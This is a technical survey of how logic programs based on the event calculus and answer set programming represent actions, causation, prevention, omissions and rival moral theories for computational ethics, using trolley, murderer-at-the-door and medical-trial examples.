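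Berreby and colleagues objected in 2015 that programs of this kind leave the link between an action and its consequences "stated rather than inferred". Their example was a trolley program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, in which one rule derives a death directly from the turned switch and a person on the side track. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) repeated the objection in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* and applied it to a 2015 chapter by Ganascia himself.

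The shortcut can also distort the moral question. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, point out that if a death is a built-in effect of pulling the switch, pulling it looks much like shooting someone. Other programs compare the world before and after, and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the train got there, this method would attribute that death to whoever was at the switch. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend that the switch affect only the movement of the train, so that any deaths follow from where the train goes.

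The event calculus is a set of logical rules for working out such sequences. Kowalski and Sergot (1986) introduced it in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, mainly for updating databases and understanding narratives. They treated events as more basic than times, so a program could include an event whose time was unknown. In an example from Kowalski (1992), Bob gives John a book, from which one can derive that John has it for a period afterwards.

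### Events and fluents

An event is something that happens at a time. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as the friend's being alive. An event's preconditions are the fluents that must hold for it to happen, and its effects are the fluents that it starts or ends. The householder's case could look like this, in an encoding that is not from the Paris group:

```
initially(friend_inside).
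initially(friend_alive).
effect(tell_truth, informed).
prec(informed, murder).
prec(friend_inside, murder).
prec(friend_alive, murder).
effect(murder, neg(friend_alive)).
automatic(murder).
```

If the householder tells the truth at time 0, the murderer is informed at time 1. The murder then happens at time 1, and the friend is dead at time 2. Without the fact `friend_inside`, the murder lacks a precondition and never happens, so the consequences of telling the truth don't need to be edited. The precondition `friend_alive` stops the murder from repeating at every later time.

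The last line makes the murder an automatic event, which occurs whenever its preconditions hold, without anyone choosing it. Berreby and colleagues added automatic events to the event calculus so that one action could set off a chain of events. Automatic events suit a train better than a murderer, because a murderer could presumably decide not to kill.

### How facts start, last and end

The listing below slightly condenses the 2015 rules for fluents, where P is a fluent, E an event and T a time. It omits conditions such as `time(T)`, which clingo requires and which also give the program a last time. Without a last time, grounding would never finish.

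```
started(P,T) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,P).
clipped(P,T) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,neg(P)).

holds(P,0)      :- initially(P).
holds(P,T+1)    :- started(P,T).
holds(P,T+1)    :- holds(P,T), not noninertial(P), not clipped(P,T).
holds(neg(P),T) :- not holds(P,T).
```

An event starts or ends ("clips") a fluent when it occurs, and the change takes effect one time step later. If one event starts a fluent while another ends it, the fluent holds at the next step, because the rule that makes a started fluent hold has no exceptions.

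Under the third `holds` rule, a fluent that holds now still holds at the next step unless some event clips it. Non-inertial fluents, such as the position of a moving train, are exceptions that last only one step unless an event renews them.

Persistence solves the frame problem, which is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. When the train in the trolley program moves from one section of track to the next, three groups of people stay alive and stay where they are. In a logic without defaults, the programmer might need six rules to establish this for that event, and more for every other event. Here a single rule covers all of them, because negation as failure makes `not clipped(P,T)` true by default. In *The Event Calculus as a Linear Logic Program*, Alexiev agrees that negation as failure is enough to solve the frame problem, but replaces it with a different logic that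 he considers better for implementation.

The drawback is that the program treats its list of events as complete. If the programmer leaves out the hitman's act, the victim stays alive in the program. The last rule treats facts in a similar way. It makes a fluent false whenever the program can't show it to be true, so a person whom the programmer forgets to list as alive counts as not alive.

### When events happen

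The rules for events, also condensed, use preconditions and priorities:

```
blocked(E,T)   :- prec(F,E), not holds(F,T).
possible(E,T)  :- not blocked(E,T).
overtaken(E,T) :- priority(D,E), possible(D,T), possible(E,T), D != E.
occurs(E,T)    :- automatic(E), possible(E,T), not overtaken(E,T).
:- not possible(E,T), occurs(E,T).
```

An event is possible if all its preconditions hold. An automatic event occurs if it is possible and no event with priority over it is possible. An action must also be possible, but it occurs only if the agent chooses it.

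These rules use `not` often, but the grounded program has no loops through `not`, because what holds at one time depends only on earlier times. Each choice of action therefore leads to exactly one course of events. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their trolley program is mostly stratified and that other logic programming tools could also run it.

### The trolley, step by step

In the trolley program, the train starts on section 0 of the main track. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. Running and crashing are automatic events. The train runs from its current section to the next, and it crashes into any group on the same section. Crashing has priority over running, so a crash stops the train.

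At time 0 the agent must either turn the switch or push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track. Doing nothing is not among the options. The appendix to the 2015 paper prints the answer set for the switch, which gives this sequence:

| Time | Where the train is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | main 0 | The agent turns the switch, and the train also runs from main 0 |
| 1 | side 0 and main 1 | The train runs from side 0; the run from main 1 is overtaken |
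| 2 | side 1 | The train runs |
| 3 | side 2 | The train runs |
| 4 | side 3 | The train hits the one person; the run from side 3 is overtaken |

The person is dead from time 5 on, and the five people on the main track survive. Berreby and colleagues use a separate set of ethical rules to determine whether the agent may turn the switch.

At time 1, the train is on two tracks at once, because the switch puts it on side 0 while the automatic run moves it from main 0 to main 1. No printed rule prevents this. The answer set confirms both positions, although it doesn't list them directly. It includes the initiation of each, and the run from main 1 could be overtaken only if the train was there.

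The paper also doesn't print the priority that gets rid of the second position. The printed one puts crashes ahead of running, but no crash is possible at time 1. By elimination, running from side 0 must have had priority over running from main 1. Without that priority, the train would continue along both tracks and hit the one person and the five people at the same time, time 4. With it, the train is no longer on the main track at time 2, because its position lasts only one step and nothing renews it. (The paper's prose makes `on(train,B)` non-inertial, while its code names a different fluent, `trainOn(B)`. The answer set fits the prose, since otherwise the train would run from side 0 again at time 2.)

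In the printed run, the five people survive because one of two runs has priority over the other. The switch took the train off main 0, but by then the train was also on main 1.

Adding a constraint that no one can be in two places would delete both answer sets, so it would not repair the program. In the answer set for the push, the onlooker is on the track and still on the bridge, because `push` has no effect that removes them from the bridge.

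Giving the switch priority over running would not work either. In the 2015 rules, an action is possible whenever its preconditions hold, even if the agent doesn't perform it. The switch would then also overtake the train's first run when the agent chose to push, and the train would vanish at time 1. A rule that depends on the switch actually occurring does work:

```
overtaken(run(train,main(0)),T) :- occurs(switch,T).
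```

The train is now only on side 0 at time 1, and it still hits the one person at time 4.

### What the later versions changed

The 2015 version has four main limits. Time consists of whole numbers, the agent acts once, at most one automatic event should occur at each time, and the outcome of every event is known. The rules enforce the limit on automatic events only if the programmer supplies enough priorities, as the train on two tracks shows.

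Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, removed priorities, so all automatic events whose preconditions hold occur together. They needed this for their medical trial example, in which a treatment cures some patients and kills others in the same step. The change would break the trolley program if its other rules stayed the same, because a crash would no longer stop the train. After hitting the onlooker, the train would go on to hit the five people.

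The 2018 version restored priorities and allowed plans. In one example, Paul finds a car wreck, gives the injured driver first aid, takes him to safety and then calls for help. Each action makes the next one possible. The 2018 version also treated not acting as an event, which the program records when an action was possible and the agent didn't perform it.

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
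| Time | whole numbers | whole numbers | whole numbers |
| Agent's choices | one action at time 0 | one action per simulation | a plan with at most one action at each time |
| Automatic events per step | one | any number | any number, subject to priorities |
| Outcomes | known | known | known |

The limits on time and outcomes remained. In the medical trial, a treatment that cures 30 patients in 100 always cures exactly 30. The 2018 paper leaves uncertainty about causes to future research. Sarmiento and colleagues let several agents act at once, as when two factories discharge waste into the same lake, but they still assume that time is counted in whole numbers and that outcomes are known.

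Standard versions of the event calculus can release a fluent from persistence. Its value is then left open, so a program can have an answer set for each possible value. The 2015, 2017 and 2018 rules do not include this feature.

### Continuous time

Recent work on the event calculus in ASP has addressed the limit on time, but for engineering rather than ethics. Its main purpose is to check the requirements for safety-critical systems before the systems are built. Earlier work of this kind found inconsistencies and a safety violation in the specification of a medical device.

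Whole-number time is a problem for such systems because a solver like clingo grounds the rules for every time point and every value. If a counter can show any whole number from 0 to 10 over times 0 to 100, the fluent for its value alone has 1,111 combinations of value and time. Changing the unit of time from seconds to milliseconds multiplies the number of time points by about a thousand.

The solver s(CASP) works backwards from a question through the rules, without grounding them, and treats time as continuous. If someone turns a light on at time 10 and off at time 20, a query for when it is on returns the whole interval after 10 and up to 20. The solver can also return the proof behind an answer.

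s(CASP) may never finish. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a bank account that starts at 10,000. The owner withdraws 8,000 at time 10 and 1,500 at time 20, which leaves 500. Since the minimum balance is 1,000, the bank charges a fee of 10, but only once. The balance is too low at every moment after time 20, but there is no first moment after time 20. To prove that the bank charged the fee at some moment, s(CASP) has to check whether it had already done so earlier, and then earlier still, without end. It doesn't even answer a question about the balance at time 5.

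The murder encoding above would have the same problem in continuous time. The murder can happen only once, but the murderer is informed at every moment after the householder's answer, so there is no first moment at which it could happen. One remedy Vašíček and colleagues propose is to make the event occur after a short fixed delay. They also added a check to s(CASP) that recognizes such endless chains, stops and warns the user, and they report that it worked on all their examples.

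Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP*, keep grounding but limit it to the moments when something happens. The program has one abstract step for each time at which events occur, plus a final one to show the last effects. Another solver works out the actual times and quantities from linear equations and inequalities. If the counter goes up at times 10 and 20, three steps are enough, however finely one measures time. For an object falling at a constant speed of 2, the equation between the first two steps is:

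height₁ = height₀ − 2 · time₁

Vašíček and colleagues implemented this with two solvers, clingcon for whole numbers and clingo-lpx for fractions. In their tests, the range of possible times and values affected how plain clingo scaled, but not how either of these versions did. Using fractions did not make scaling worse. The user has to fix the number of steps in advance, so the implementation tries more and more steps until it finds a solution. Vašíček and colleagues claim that it terminates only for problems that have a solution.

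The trolley program would gain little from this method. Something happens at every time from 0 to 4, so it would still need six steps. The method helps more when long periods pass between events, or when a quantity changes continuously.

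## Causing, enabling and preventing

The event calculus derives what happens after the householder answers the murderer. To assign responsibility, a program must also determine which of those events happened because of the answer. It also needs a way to represent avoided harms, since a householder who saves his friend deserves credit for preventing the murder.

### Consequences and prevented events

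In 2015, Berreby and colleagues defined consequences through preconditions and effects. A fluent is a consequence of an event if the event occurs and has the fluent as an effect, and the fluent holds at the next step. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is a precondition of the event and holds when the event occurs. Consequences of consequences also count. The rules therefore link the householder's answer to the murderer being informed, then to the murder, and then to the death.

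The 2015 rules consider only what actually happened. Berreby and colleagues reject the simpler definition, that one event causes another if the other would not have happened without it, because of a standard example. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands by with a second rock and would have thrown it if she had not. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so on the simpler definition she did not cause it to break. Under the 2015 rules, the broken bottle is a consequence of her throw because the throw occurred and broke it.

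These rules link consequences without comparing times, so an event can count as a consequence of a later action. Suppose a neighbour tells the murderer where the friend is at time 1, the murder happens at time 2, and the householder, unaware of this, tells the murderer again at time 3. Under the rules, the murderer's being informed is a consequence of the householder's answer, and the murder is a consequence of his being informed, so the murder counts as a consequence of an answer given after it. The 2018 version fixes this by requiring each link in a chain to have a later time than the one before.

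Prevention is harder to define because the prevented event is not there to trace. One could run the program with and without the action, but comparing the answer sets would take a further step outside the solver. Berreby and colleagues instead let one event prevent another if three conditions hold:

1. The first event ends a fluent that the second needs, either directly or through a chain of other events.
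2. All other preconditions of the second event hold.
3. The second event does not occur.

Without the second condition, a driver who stopped on an empty road would count as having prevented a collision. The condition doesn't quite guarantee that the second event would have happened without the first, although Berreby and colleagues claim it does. If Suzy catches a ball on its way to a window, and Billy is standing behind her ready to catch it, her catch meets all three conditions even though the window was safe anyway.

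In the trolley program, the solver correctly derives that turning the switch prevents the crash into the five people, but for the wrong reason. The derivation relies on the switch ending the train's position on section 0 of the main track, from which a chain of runs leads to the five. But the train was leaving section 0 anyway, and the five survived only because the run on the side track had priority.

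### Four relations

Berreby and colleagues replaced these two relations with four in 2018. An event can make a precondition true or end one, and the precondition can belong to an automatic event or to somebody's choice:

| | Automatic event | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a precondition true | causes | enables |
| Ends a precondition | prevents | excludes |

Their example closely resembles the murderer's case. If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. The two cases differ because people cannot be fully causally responsible for what others choose, though the law may still hold them liable.

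In shortened form, the rules for causing and enabling are:

```
r(causes,E,T,F)  :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), holds(F,T+1).
r(causes,F,T,U)  :- holds(F,T), prec(F,U), occurs(U,T), automatic(U).
r(enables,F,T,A) :- holds(F,T), prec(F,A), occurs(A,T), action(A).
r(R,E,T1,D)      :- r(causes,E,T1,C), r(R,C,T2,D), T2 > T1.
```

The last rule extends a chain only through links of causing. If John enables Pat's action and that action causes Sam's death, the program derives no relation between John and the death. Berreby and colleagues left such combinations open because each needs a philosophical decision. For example, it is unclear what to call the relation between an event that enables an action and something that action prevents.

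Kant's example of a servant who lies that his master is not at home raises a similar difficulty. If the lie sends away a guard who would have stopped the master's crime, it excludes the guard's intervention. The program has no relation for excluding something that would have excluded a crime. If the programmer lists the guard's absence as a precondition of the crime, the lie enables the crime, but otherwise the program cannot connect the two.

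Legal philosophers disagree about whether enabling should count as causing. Michael Moore, and H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, hold that someone who merely makes another person's wrong possible does not cause the resulting evil. John Gardner holds that an accomplice does cause it. Berreby and colleagues show that a program can adopt Gardner's view with one more rule:

```
r(causes,E,T1,U) :- r(enables,E,T1,I), r(causes,I,T2,U),
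                    event(E), automatic(U), T1 < T2.
```

With this rule, John also causes Sam's death. The event calculus gives no reason to include the rule or leave it out, so the programmer has to choose.

### Omissions

People can be to blame for doing nothing, as when someone lets a child drown. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are events at all, and about whether letting something happen is morally different from doing it. Berreby and colleagues treat omissions as events so that later ethical rules can distinguish them from actions, but they leave the moral question open. Each omission corresponds to one possible action, so someone who could have done five things and did none commits five omissions.

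An omission changes nothing in the world, but it counts as having the opposite effects of the omitted action when causes are traced. If turning off a light makes the room dark, then not turning it off causes the room to stay lit.

This works only if actions never make true what is already true, an assumption that Berreby and colleagues state. For example, telling the murderer the truth makes him informed, so not telling him has the effect of making him uninformed. If the murderer already knows where the friend is and the householder stays silent, then under the printed rules the murderer stops knowing. To avoid this, the programmer must add a precondition that the householder can tell him only if the murderer doesn't already know.

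Another rule is meant to stop the same omission from recurring. It makes an action impossible for one step after the agent omits it. The action then becomes possible again, so under the rules as printed, a person who does nothing commits the same omission at every other step.

A person can also enable an omission. If a donor gives money to a charity for medical supplies and the charity never distributes them, the donor has made the failure possible but still deserves credit for the gift. If someone knowingly hands an alcoholic a cocktail and the alcoholic refuses it, the alcoholic may deserve extra praise, but the person who offered it is still to blame. By contrast, excluding an action also excludes its omission. If John hides Pat's weapon, Pat can neither shoot Sam nor decide to spare him.

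### Testing a causal link against other scenarios

The four relations describe only what happened, but responsibility often depends on the alternatives. Berreby and colleagues therefore generate alternative scenarios by reversing choices, and subject each causal link to four tests. For a choice that led to an outcome, the tests are:

| Test | It holds if |
|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual validity | the outcome disappears when one reverses this choice and keeps everything else equal |
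| Cruciality | the outcome occurs in no scenario without the choice |
| Extrinsic necessity | the outcome occurs in every scenario without the choice |
| Elicited necessity | the outcome occurs in every scenario with the choice |

All these scenarios share the same history up to the choice. Let A be the set of scenarios without the choice, B the set with it, and O the set in which the outcome occurs. Cruciality then means A ∩ O = ∅, extrinsic necessity means A ⊆ O, and elicited necessity means B ⊆ O. For prevented outcomes, O is instead the set in which the outcome does not occur.

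The example of Paul at the car wreck illustrates the first two tests. After Paul calls for help, the injured driver recovers fully. Without the call, everything else being equal, the driver would have recovered only partially, so the link between the call and the full recovery is counterfactually valid. But the call is not crucial, because without it muscle rehabilitation would have become possible, and that also leads to full recovery.

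The first test leaves out rehabilitation because actions that become possible only in the alternative scenario do not occur there by default. If Billy's throw becomes possible only when Suzy doesn't throw, he stands still in the alternative scenario and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw then passes the test, although the story was meant as a counterexample to it. The cruciality test does account for Billy's throw, because it covers everything that people could have done. The programmer could also make his throw an automatic event.

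A crucial choice is always counterfactually valid, and a counterfactually valid link never has an extrinsically necessary outcome. Only four of the eight combinations of results from these three tests are therefore possible.

Cruciality and elicited necessity tend to increase responsibility, while extrinsic necessity tends to reduce it. If a car hits a pedestrian crossing a motorway, and the next car would certainly have hit them otherwise, we would hesitate to hold the first driver fully liable. But a gang member who commits a murder can't excuse himself by saying that another member would have done it.

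Berreby and colleagues also combine the two kinds of necessity to encode a definition by the logician Emiliano Lorini and others, under which an agent is actively causally responsible for an outcome if the agent's choice made it unavoidable and it could have been avoided without that choice. In the reverse case, the outcome was certain without the choice and uncertain with it. A surgeon whose patient dies in a last-chance operation would be in this position, and the choice to operate looks more like an attempt to prevent the death than to cause it.

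Their examples mention what the agent knows, but their rules do not take it into account. In one example, a cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in to turn it off, and a fire starts. In another, a cook leaves because he expects the next baker to turn off the oven, but the baker never arrives. The tests distinguish the two cases by whether anybody could have intervened. If the second cook is mistaken and no baker can come, the program treats him the same as the first.

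### The murderer's two answers

This example applies the 2018 relations and tests to the householder. It is not from the Paris group, and its results come from working through the rules by hand. The householder, who believes that his friend is at home, speaks at most once, at time 1. If he tells the truth, the murderer goes into the house. If he lies that the friend has gone out, the murderer goes into the street.

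```
effect(truth, murderer(house)).
effect(lie, murderer(street)).
prec(murderer(P), attack(P)) :- place(P).
prec(friend(P), attack(P))   :- place(P).
effect(attack(P), wounded)   :- place(P).
prec(wounded, death).
automatic(death).
```

The attack is an action, so the murderer can choose not to carry it out. In the table, he attacks whenever he can. The two lower rows show Kant's case in which the friend has slipped out unnoticed.

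| Where the friend is | Answer | What happens | Relation to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | truth | attack in the house | the truth enables it |
| house | lie | no attack | not telling the truth excludes one in the house |
| street | truth | no attack | not lying excludes one in the street |
| street | lie | attack in the street | the lie enables it |

In the second row, the lie itself has no relation to the attack that didn't happen, because it ends nothing that an attack in the house requires. The householder's omission of the truth excludes the attack, and silence would have involved the same omission. The lie itself counts as excluding the attack only if the murderer would have searched the house after getting no answer and the program includes a fluent for his readiness to search, which the lie ends.

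The tests give the same results for the truth in the first row and the lie in the last. Each answer's link to the attack is counterfactually valid, and each answer is crucial to the attack because no other answer leads the murderer to the same place. The attack is not extrinsically necessary, because the householder could have stayed silent. Neither answer makes the attack unavoidable, because the murderer can still refrain. If a neighbour could also have told the murderer that the friend was at home, the truth would no longer be crucial. Its link to the attack would still be counterfactually valid, because the neighbour says nothing by default.

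The printed code gives a different result for elicited necessity. When the outcome is an action, the code checks only whether the agent could choose to perform it. The murderer has that choice under both answers, so the code treats his opportunity to attack as unavoidable. The paper's definition depends instead on whether the attack itself was unavoidable.

A small change in how the programmer describes the murderer has larger effects. If the attack is an automatic event, as in the murder program of the previous section, telling the truth (first row) causes the attack and the death, makes both unavoidable, and satisfies Lorini's definition of active responsibility. If the attack is the murderer's choice, telling the truth has no relation to the death unless the programmer adds Gardner's rule.

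Adding more choices by the murderer weakens the connection further. If the murderer first decides to search the house and then decides to attack, the householder's truthful answer enables only the search. The search enables the attack, but enabling does not carry over from one choice to the next, so the answer is not connected to the attack. Gardner's rule would still connect the answer to the death. Without that rule, a programmer can remove the householder from the causal history just by describing the murderer's conduct in more detail.

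### The NESS test

The 2018 paper left overdetermination, where an outcome has more causes than it needs, to later work. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers hits first. His hits a moment later. The effect of his hit is a broken bottle, and the bottle is broken at the next step, so under the rules as printed his hit is also a cause, unless the programmer has made an intact bottle a precondition of hitting it.

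Sarmiento and colleagues dealt with such cases by formalizing the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985 for tort law. Under this test, a condition causes an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The condition needn't be necessary for the outcome itself, because another sufficient set may also exist.

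The main example has two versions. A village gets its drinking water from a river that flows out of a lake, and its water plant can't treat the water once pollution reaches a threshold. One factory makes internet-connected speakers and discharges waste into the lake. Another makes life-saving medicines. A separate plant normally treats that factory's waste and makes it harmless, but the plant has broken down. Waste from either factory is enough to cut off the village's water.

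- In the preemptive case, the speaker factory starts production first and the medicine factory starts a few hours later.
- In the duplicative case, both factories start at the same time.

Under the simple counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, neither factory is a cause in either case, because the other would have cut off the water anyway. Under the NESS test, only the speaker factory is a cause in the preemptive case, while both are causes in the duplicative case.

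Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's more sophisticated counterfactual definition also handles overdetermination. It lets one remove the supposed cause while holding other facts fixed, even if the resulting situation could not occur. In Suzy and Billy's case, one removes Suzy's throw and still supposes that Billy's rock misses. Halpern has admitted that this violates the way the world works. Sarmiento and colleagues want a causal inquiry based only on facts, so they prefer Wright's approach.

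Their formal definition starts from an event's actual effects, which exclude anything that was already true. For a set of events E in a state L:

actualEff(E, L) = { l : l is an effect of some event in E, and l is not in L }

An event at time t is a direct cause of a fact at a later time if the fact was false at t, the event made it true, and it stayed true until the later time. The 2018 rules check neither that the fact was false before nor that it stayed true. If the condition for an outcome consists of parts joined by "and", the causes of each part count as causes of the outcome. If the parts are joined by "or", the causes of each true part count.

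The duplicative case then runs as follows:

| Time | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both factories start production | their operators choose to |
| 1 | waste enters the lake | there is waste from speakers, or from medicines with the treatment plant broken |
| 2 | the water plant fails | pollution is too high |
| 3 | the village has no water | the plant failed |

Tracing the chain backwards leads to both factories and the broken treatment plant, which the program represents as an event before time 0. In the preemptive case, the medicine factory starts at time 1 and contributes to a discharge at time 2. The pollution is already too high by then, so this discharge has no actual effect on it, and the chain from the medicine factory to the village is incomplete.

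The second discharge doubles the pollution in the story, but the program has only one fluent for pollution, which is true when the level is too high. The programmer's choice of fluents thus determines which effects the program can trace.

### What the theorems establish

In an extended version of their 2022 paper, Sarmiento and colleagues translated the definition into ASP. With shortened names, and leaving out the rules for "and" and "or", the main part is:

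```
direct(o(E,T),h(F,T+1)) :- initiated(E,F,T).
direct(X,h(L,T+1)) :- direct(X,h(L,T)), holds(L,T+1).
ness(X,H) :- direct(X,H).
ness(X,H) :- actual(X,Y), ness(Y,H).
actual(X,o(U,T)) :- ness(X,h(C,T)), trigger(U,C),
                    occurs(U,T), automatic(U).
```

Here `o` means that an event occurs, and `h` means that a fact or condition is true. The first rule applies only if the event makes a fact true that was false before. The second carries the cause forward for as long as that fact, L, stays true. The last rule makes X a cause of an automatic event if X is a cause of the condition that triggered it, and the fourth continues the causal chain from that event.

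Three theorems show that the program is sound and complete for direct causes, indirect causes and causes of events. Every cause it derives satisfies the formal definition, and it derives every cause that does. The theorems assume that conditions are written in a standard form, as alternatives joined by "or" with no redundant parts. They rule out the kind of mismatch between code and definition that affects elicited necessity in the 2018 paper. But they do not establish that Wright's test is the right account of causation, or that the programmer listed the right events.

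An electric circuit example shows how much depends on that list. A person is strapped to electrodes, and current flows if the power is on and at least one of three switches is closed. At the start, switch 1 is closed and the power is off. At time 0, one person opens switch 1 and another closes switch 2. At time 1, a third person closes switch 3 and a fourth turns on the power. Sarmiento and colleagues count closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power as causes of the shock. Switch 1 is not involved, because it was open by then.

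In a variation not in the paper, the programmer could replace the conditions about separate switches with a single fluent, "the circuit is ready", which closing any switch makes true. Closing switch 2 would then make the circuit ready, so closing switch 3 a moment later would have no actual effect. The third person would no longer be a cause of the shock, even though everyone acts as before and the current flows at the same time.

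The translation also does not trace causes through choices, because its last rule covers only automatic events. If the murderer chooses to attack, the householder's answer does not count as a cause of the death. Sarmiento and colleagues want to add enabling later, as when someone makes a burglary possible by leaving a door open. They also leave prevention to future work, because it is more complicated when several events can happen at once.

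### More than one sufficient cause

Later work concentrated on overdetermination. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, represented the world as a network of states connected by sets of events. They used it to give exact definitions of four types of case that earlier writers had mostly described in ordinary language:

| Type | Example |
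|---|---|
| Duplicative | two assassins each pour a lethal dose into the same drink |
| Trumping | a boat stops at a collapsed bridge, and a second collapsed bridge farther on also blocks the river |
| Early preemption | one assassin poisons a traveller's water, another empties the container, and the traveller dies of thirst |
| Late preemption | one forest fire burns down a house just before another reaches it |

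The main example is a firing squad that uses an electric chair instead of guns. Two people each control a switch, and either switch alone completes the circuit. Firing squads deliberately overdetermine the death so that no one can tell whose shot was fatal.

Sarmiento and colleagues leave the definition of causation open here so that other researchers can check how any given definition handles each type. They also specify which events would occur in every state at every time, including states the actual story never reaches. A program can then represent Billy's intention to throw if Suzy doesn't, which the 2018 default ignored.

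The same approach also applies outside ethics. *Temporalité et causalité en argumentation abstraite* (Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2023) uses an action language and ASP to trace the direct and indirect consequences of presenting arguments in a particular order.

### From causes to blame

Wright distinguished three stages in deciding whether someone is legally responsible for an injury. A court first asks whether the person's conduct was of a kind that can create liability, such as intentional or negligent conduct. It then asks whether that conduct contributed to the injury, and finally whether other causes reduce or remove the responsibility. Sarmiento and colleagues formalize only the second stage, because the other two involve policy choices. In the circuit example, a court might treat the person who closed switch 3 more leniently because switch 2 was already closed, but that person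 is still a cause of the shock.

The other two stages matter most in the murderer's case. A householder who lies to save his friend and one who lies to get him killed can produce the same chain of events. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that they handle intention only implicitly. The chain also omits what the householder believed, so an answer that unexpectedly leads the murderer to the friend is represented the same way as one that predictably does.

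Kant holds the householder responsible for the death if he lies, but not if he tells the truth. Under the 2018 relations, both answers only enable the attack, so the householder who lies bears less responsibility than Kant assigns him. Under Gardner's rule, both answers cause the death, so the householder who tells the truth bears more responsibility than Kant assigns him.

One could get Kant's result by restricting Gardner's rule to lies. But whether an answer causes a death would then depend on whether it was honest, which mixes the stages that Wright wanted to keep apart. It would be better to leave the causal relations unchanged and use them in a separate rule for liability, like the one suggested for Pablo's lie. This version is not in any of these papers either:

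```
answerable(E,U) :- lie(E), r(enables,E,T1,I), r(causes,I,T2,U), T1 < T2.
```

As in Pablo's case, the condition `lie(E)` must depend on what the speaker believed.

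## Rival theories of right action in one framework

A program that can trace the consequences of an action still needs a standard for judging them, and moral theories differ on what that standard is. Programs written for one theory at a time are hard to compare because they may also describe the case differently. The 2017 framework of Berreby and colleagues avoids this problem by applying several theories to the same events.

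### Four models

The framework consists of four logic programs, written F = ⟨A, C, G, R⟩:

- The action model A uses the event calculus to work out what happens after each action.
- The causal model C determines which later events are consequences of the action.
- The model of the good G determines which events are good or bad, and by how much.
- The model of the right R classifies each action as permissible or impermissible.

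The first two models are meant to contain no ethics. A theory that ignores outcomes does not need G. To see what difference a moral assumption makes, one replaces the model that contains it and keeps the other three.

The program simulates each available action separately from the same starting point, but keeps all the simulations in one answer set. Theories that compare actions need this, because a rule can't refer to what happens in another answer set.

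### Values, rights and weights

The framework has two ways of defining the good, shown here in simplified notation. The first uses values, such as helpfulness:

```
good(E,X,M) :- value(M), involves(E,X), displays(E,M).
bad(E,X,M)  :- value(M), involves(E,X), displays(E,neg(M)).
```

An event E that involves X people is good if it displays the value M and bad if it displays the opposite. An event that does neither is neutral. The second way uses rights:

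```
good(E,X,M) :- right(M), involves(E,X), not violates(E,M).
bad(E,X,M)  :- right(M), involves(E,X), violates(E,M).
```

Here `not` is negation as failure, so any event that involves people and does not violate a right counts as good rather than neutral.

The program then gives each event a weight. For each good or bad aspect of the event, it multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for the kind of people they are and a weight for the value or right at stake. It adds the products for the good aspects and subtracts those for the bad ones. The programmer chooses the weights for kinds of people and for values or rights, and could make saving a child count for more than saving an adult. The weight of an action is the sum of the weights of its consequences.

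### Six theories of the right

With the simulations and times left out, the main rules are:

```
imp(pureBad,A)  :- badCons(A), not goodCons(A).
imp(leastBad,A) :- worstCons(A,E), worstCons(B,D), worse(E,D), A != B.
imp(benCosts,A) :- weightAct(A,N), N < 0.
imp(actUti,A)   :- weightAct(A,N), weightAct(B,M), N < M.
imp(ruleUti,A)  :- instance(A,R), weightRule(R,N), N < 0.
imp(conduct,A)  :- cons(A,kill(X,G)).
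```

Each rule states when an action is impermissible, and a theory permits whatever it does not forbid. The first rule forbids actions whose only morally relevant consequences are bad. The second forbids an action if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some alternative. This is close to Ganascia's rule of choosing the least unjust act, but here the weights determine the ranking.

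The next two theories use an action's total weight. Weighing benefits against costs forbids any action with a negative total, while act utilitarianism forbids any action with a lower total than another. Rule utilitarianism adds up the weights of all actions that fall under the same rule and forbids them all if the sum is negative.

The last line, a prohibition on killing, is an example of a code of conduct. It forbids any action that leads to a death, even a death that nobody wanted. A code could also prohibit an action directly, whatever its consequences, as Kant's rule against lying does.

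### The medical trial

A doctor must choose one of three experimental treatments for 100 patients with a disease that is harrowing to live with. One treatment, Gamma, kills 30 patients, and 30 of those it cures recover only because they receive organs from the patients it killed.

| Treatment | Cured | Dead | Unchanged | Total by helpfulness | Total by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
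| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Berreby and colleagues give the totals by helpfulness, which are cures minus deaths. The totals by right to life are not in their paper and come from applying its rules by hand. Under right to life, unchanged patients count as good along with cured ones, so Alpha's total is 15 + 65 − 20 = 60.

Berreby and colleagues report these verdicts, where "yes" means that the treatment is permissible. The first three columns of verdicts use helpfulness and the last three the right to life:

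| Theory | Alpha, helpfulness | Beta, helpfulness | Gamma, helpfulness | Alpha, life | Beta, life | Gamma, life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Least bad consequence | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Benefits against costs | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Act utilitarianism | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rule utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
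| Code against killing | no | no | no | no | no | no |
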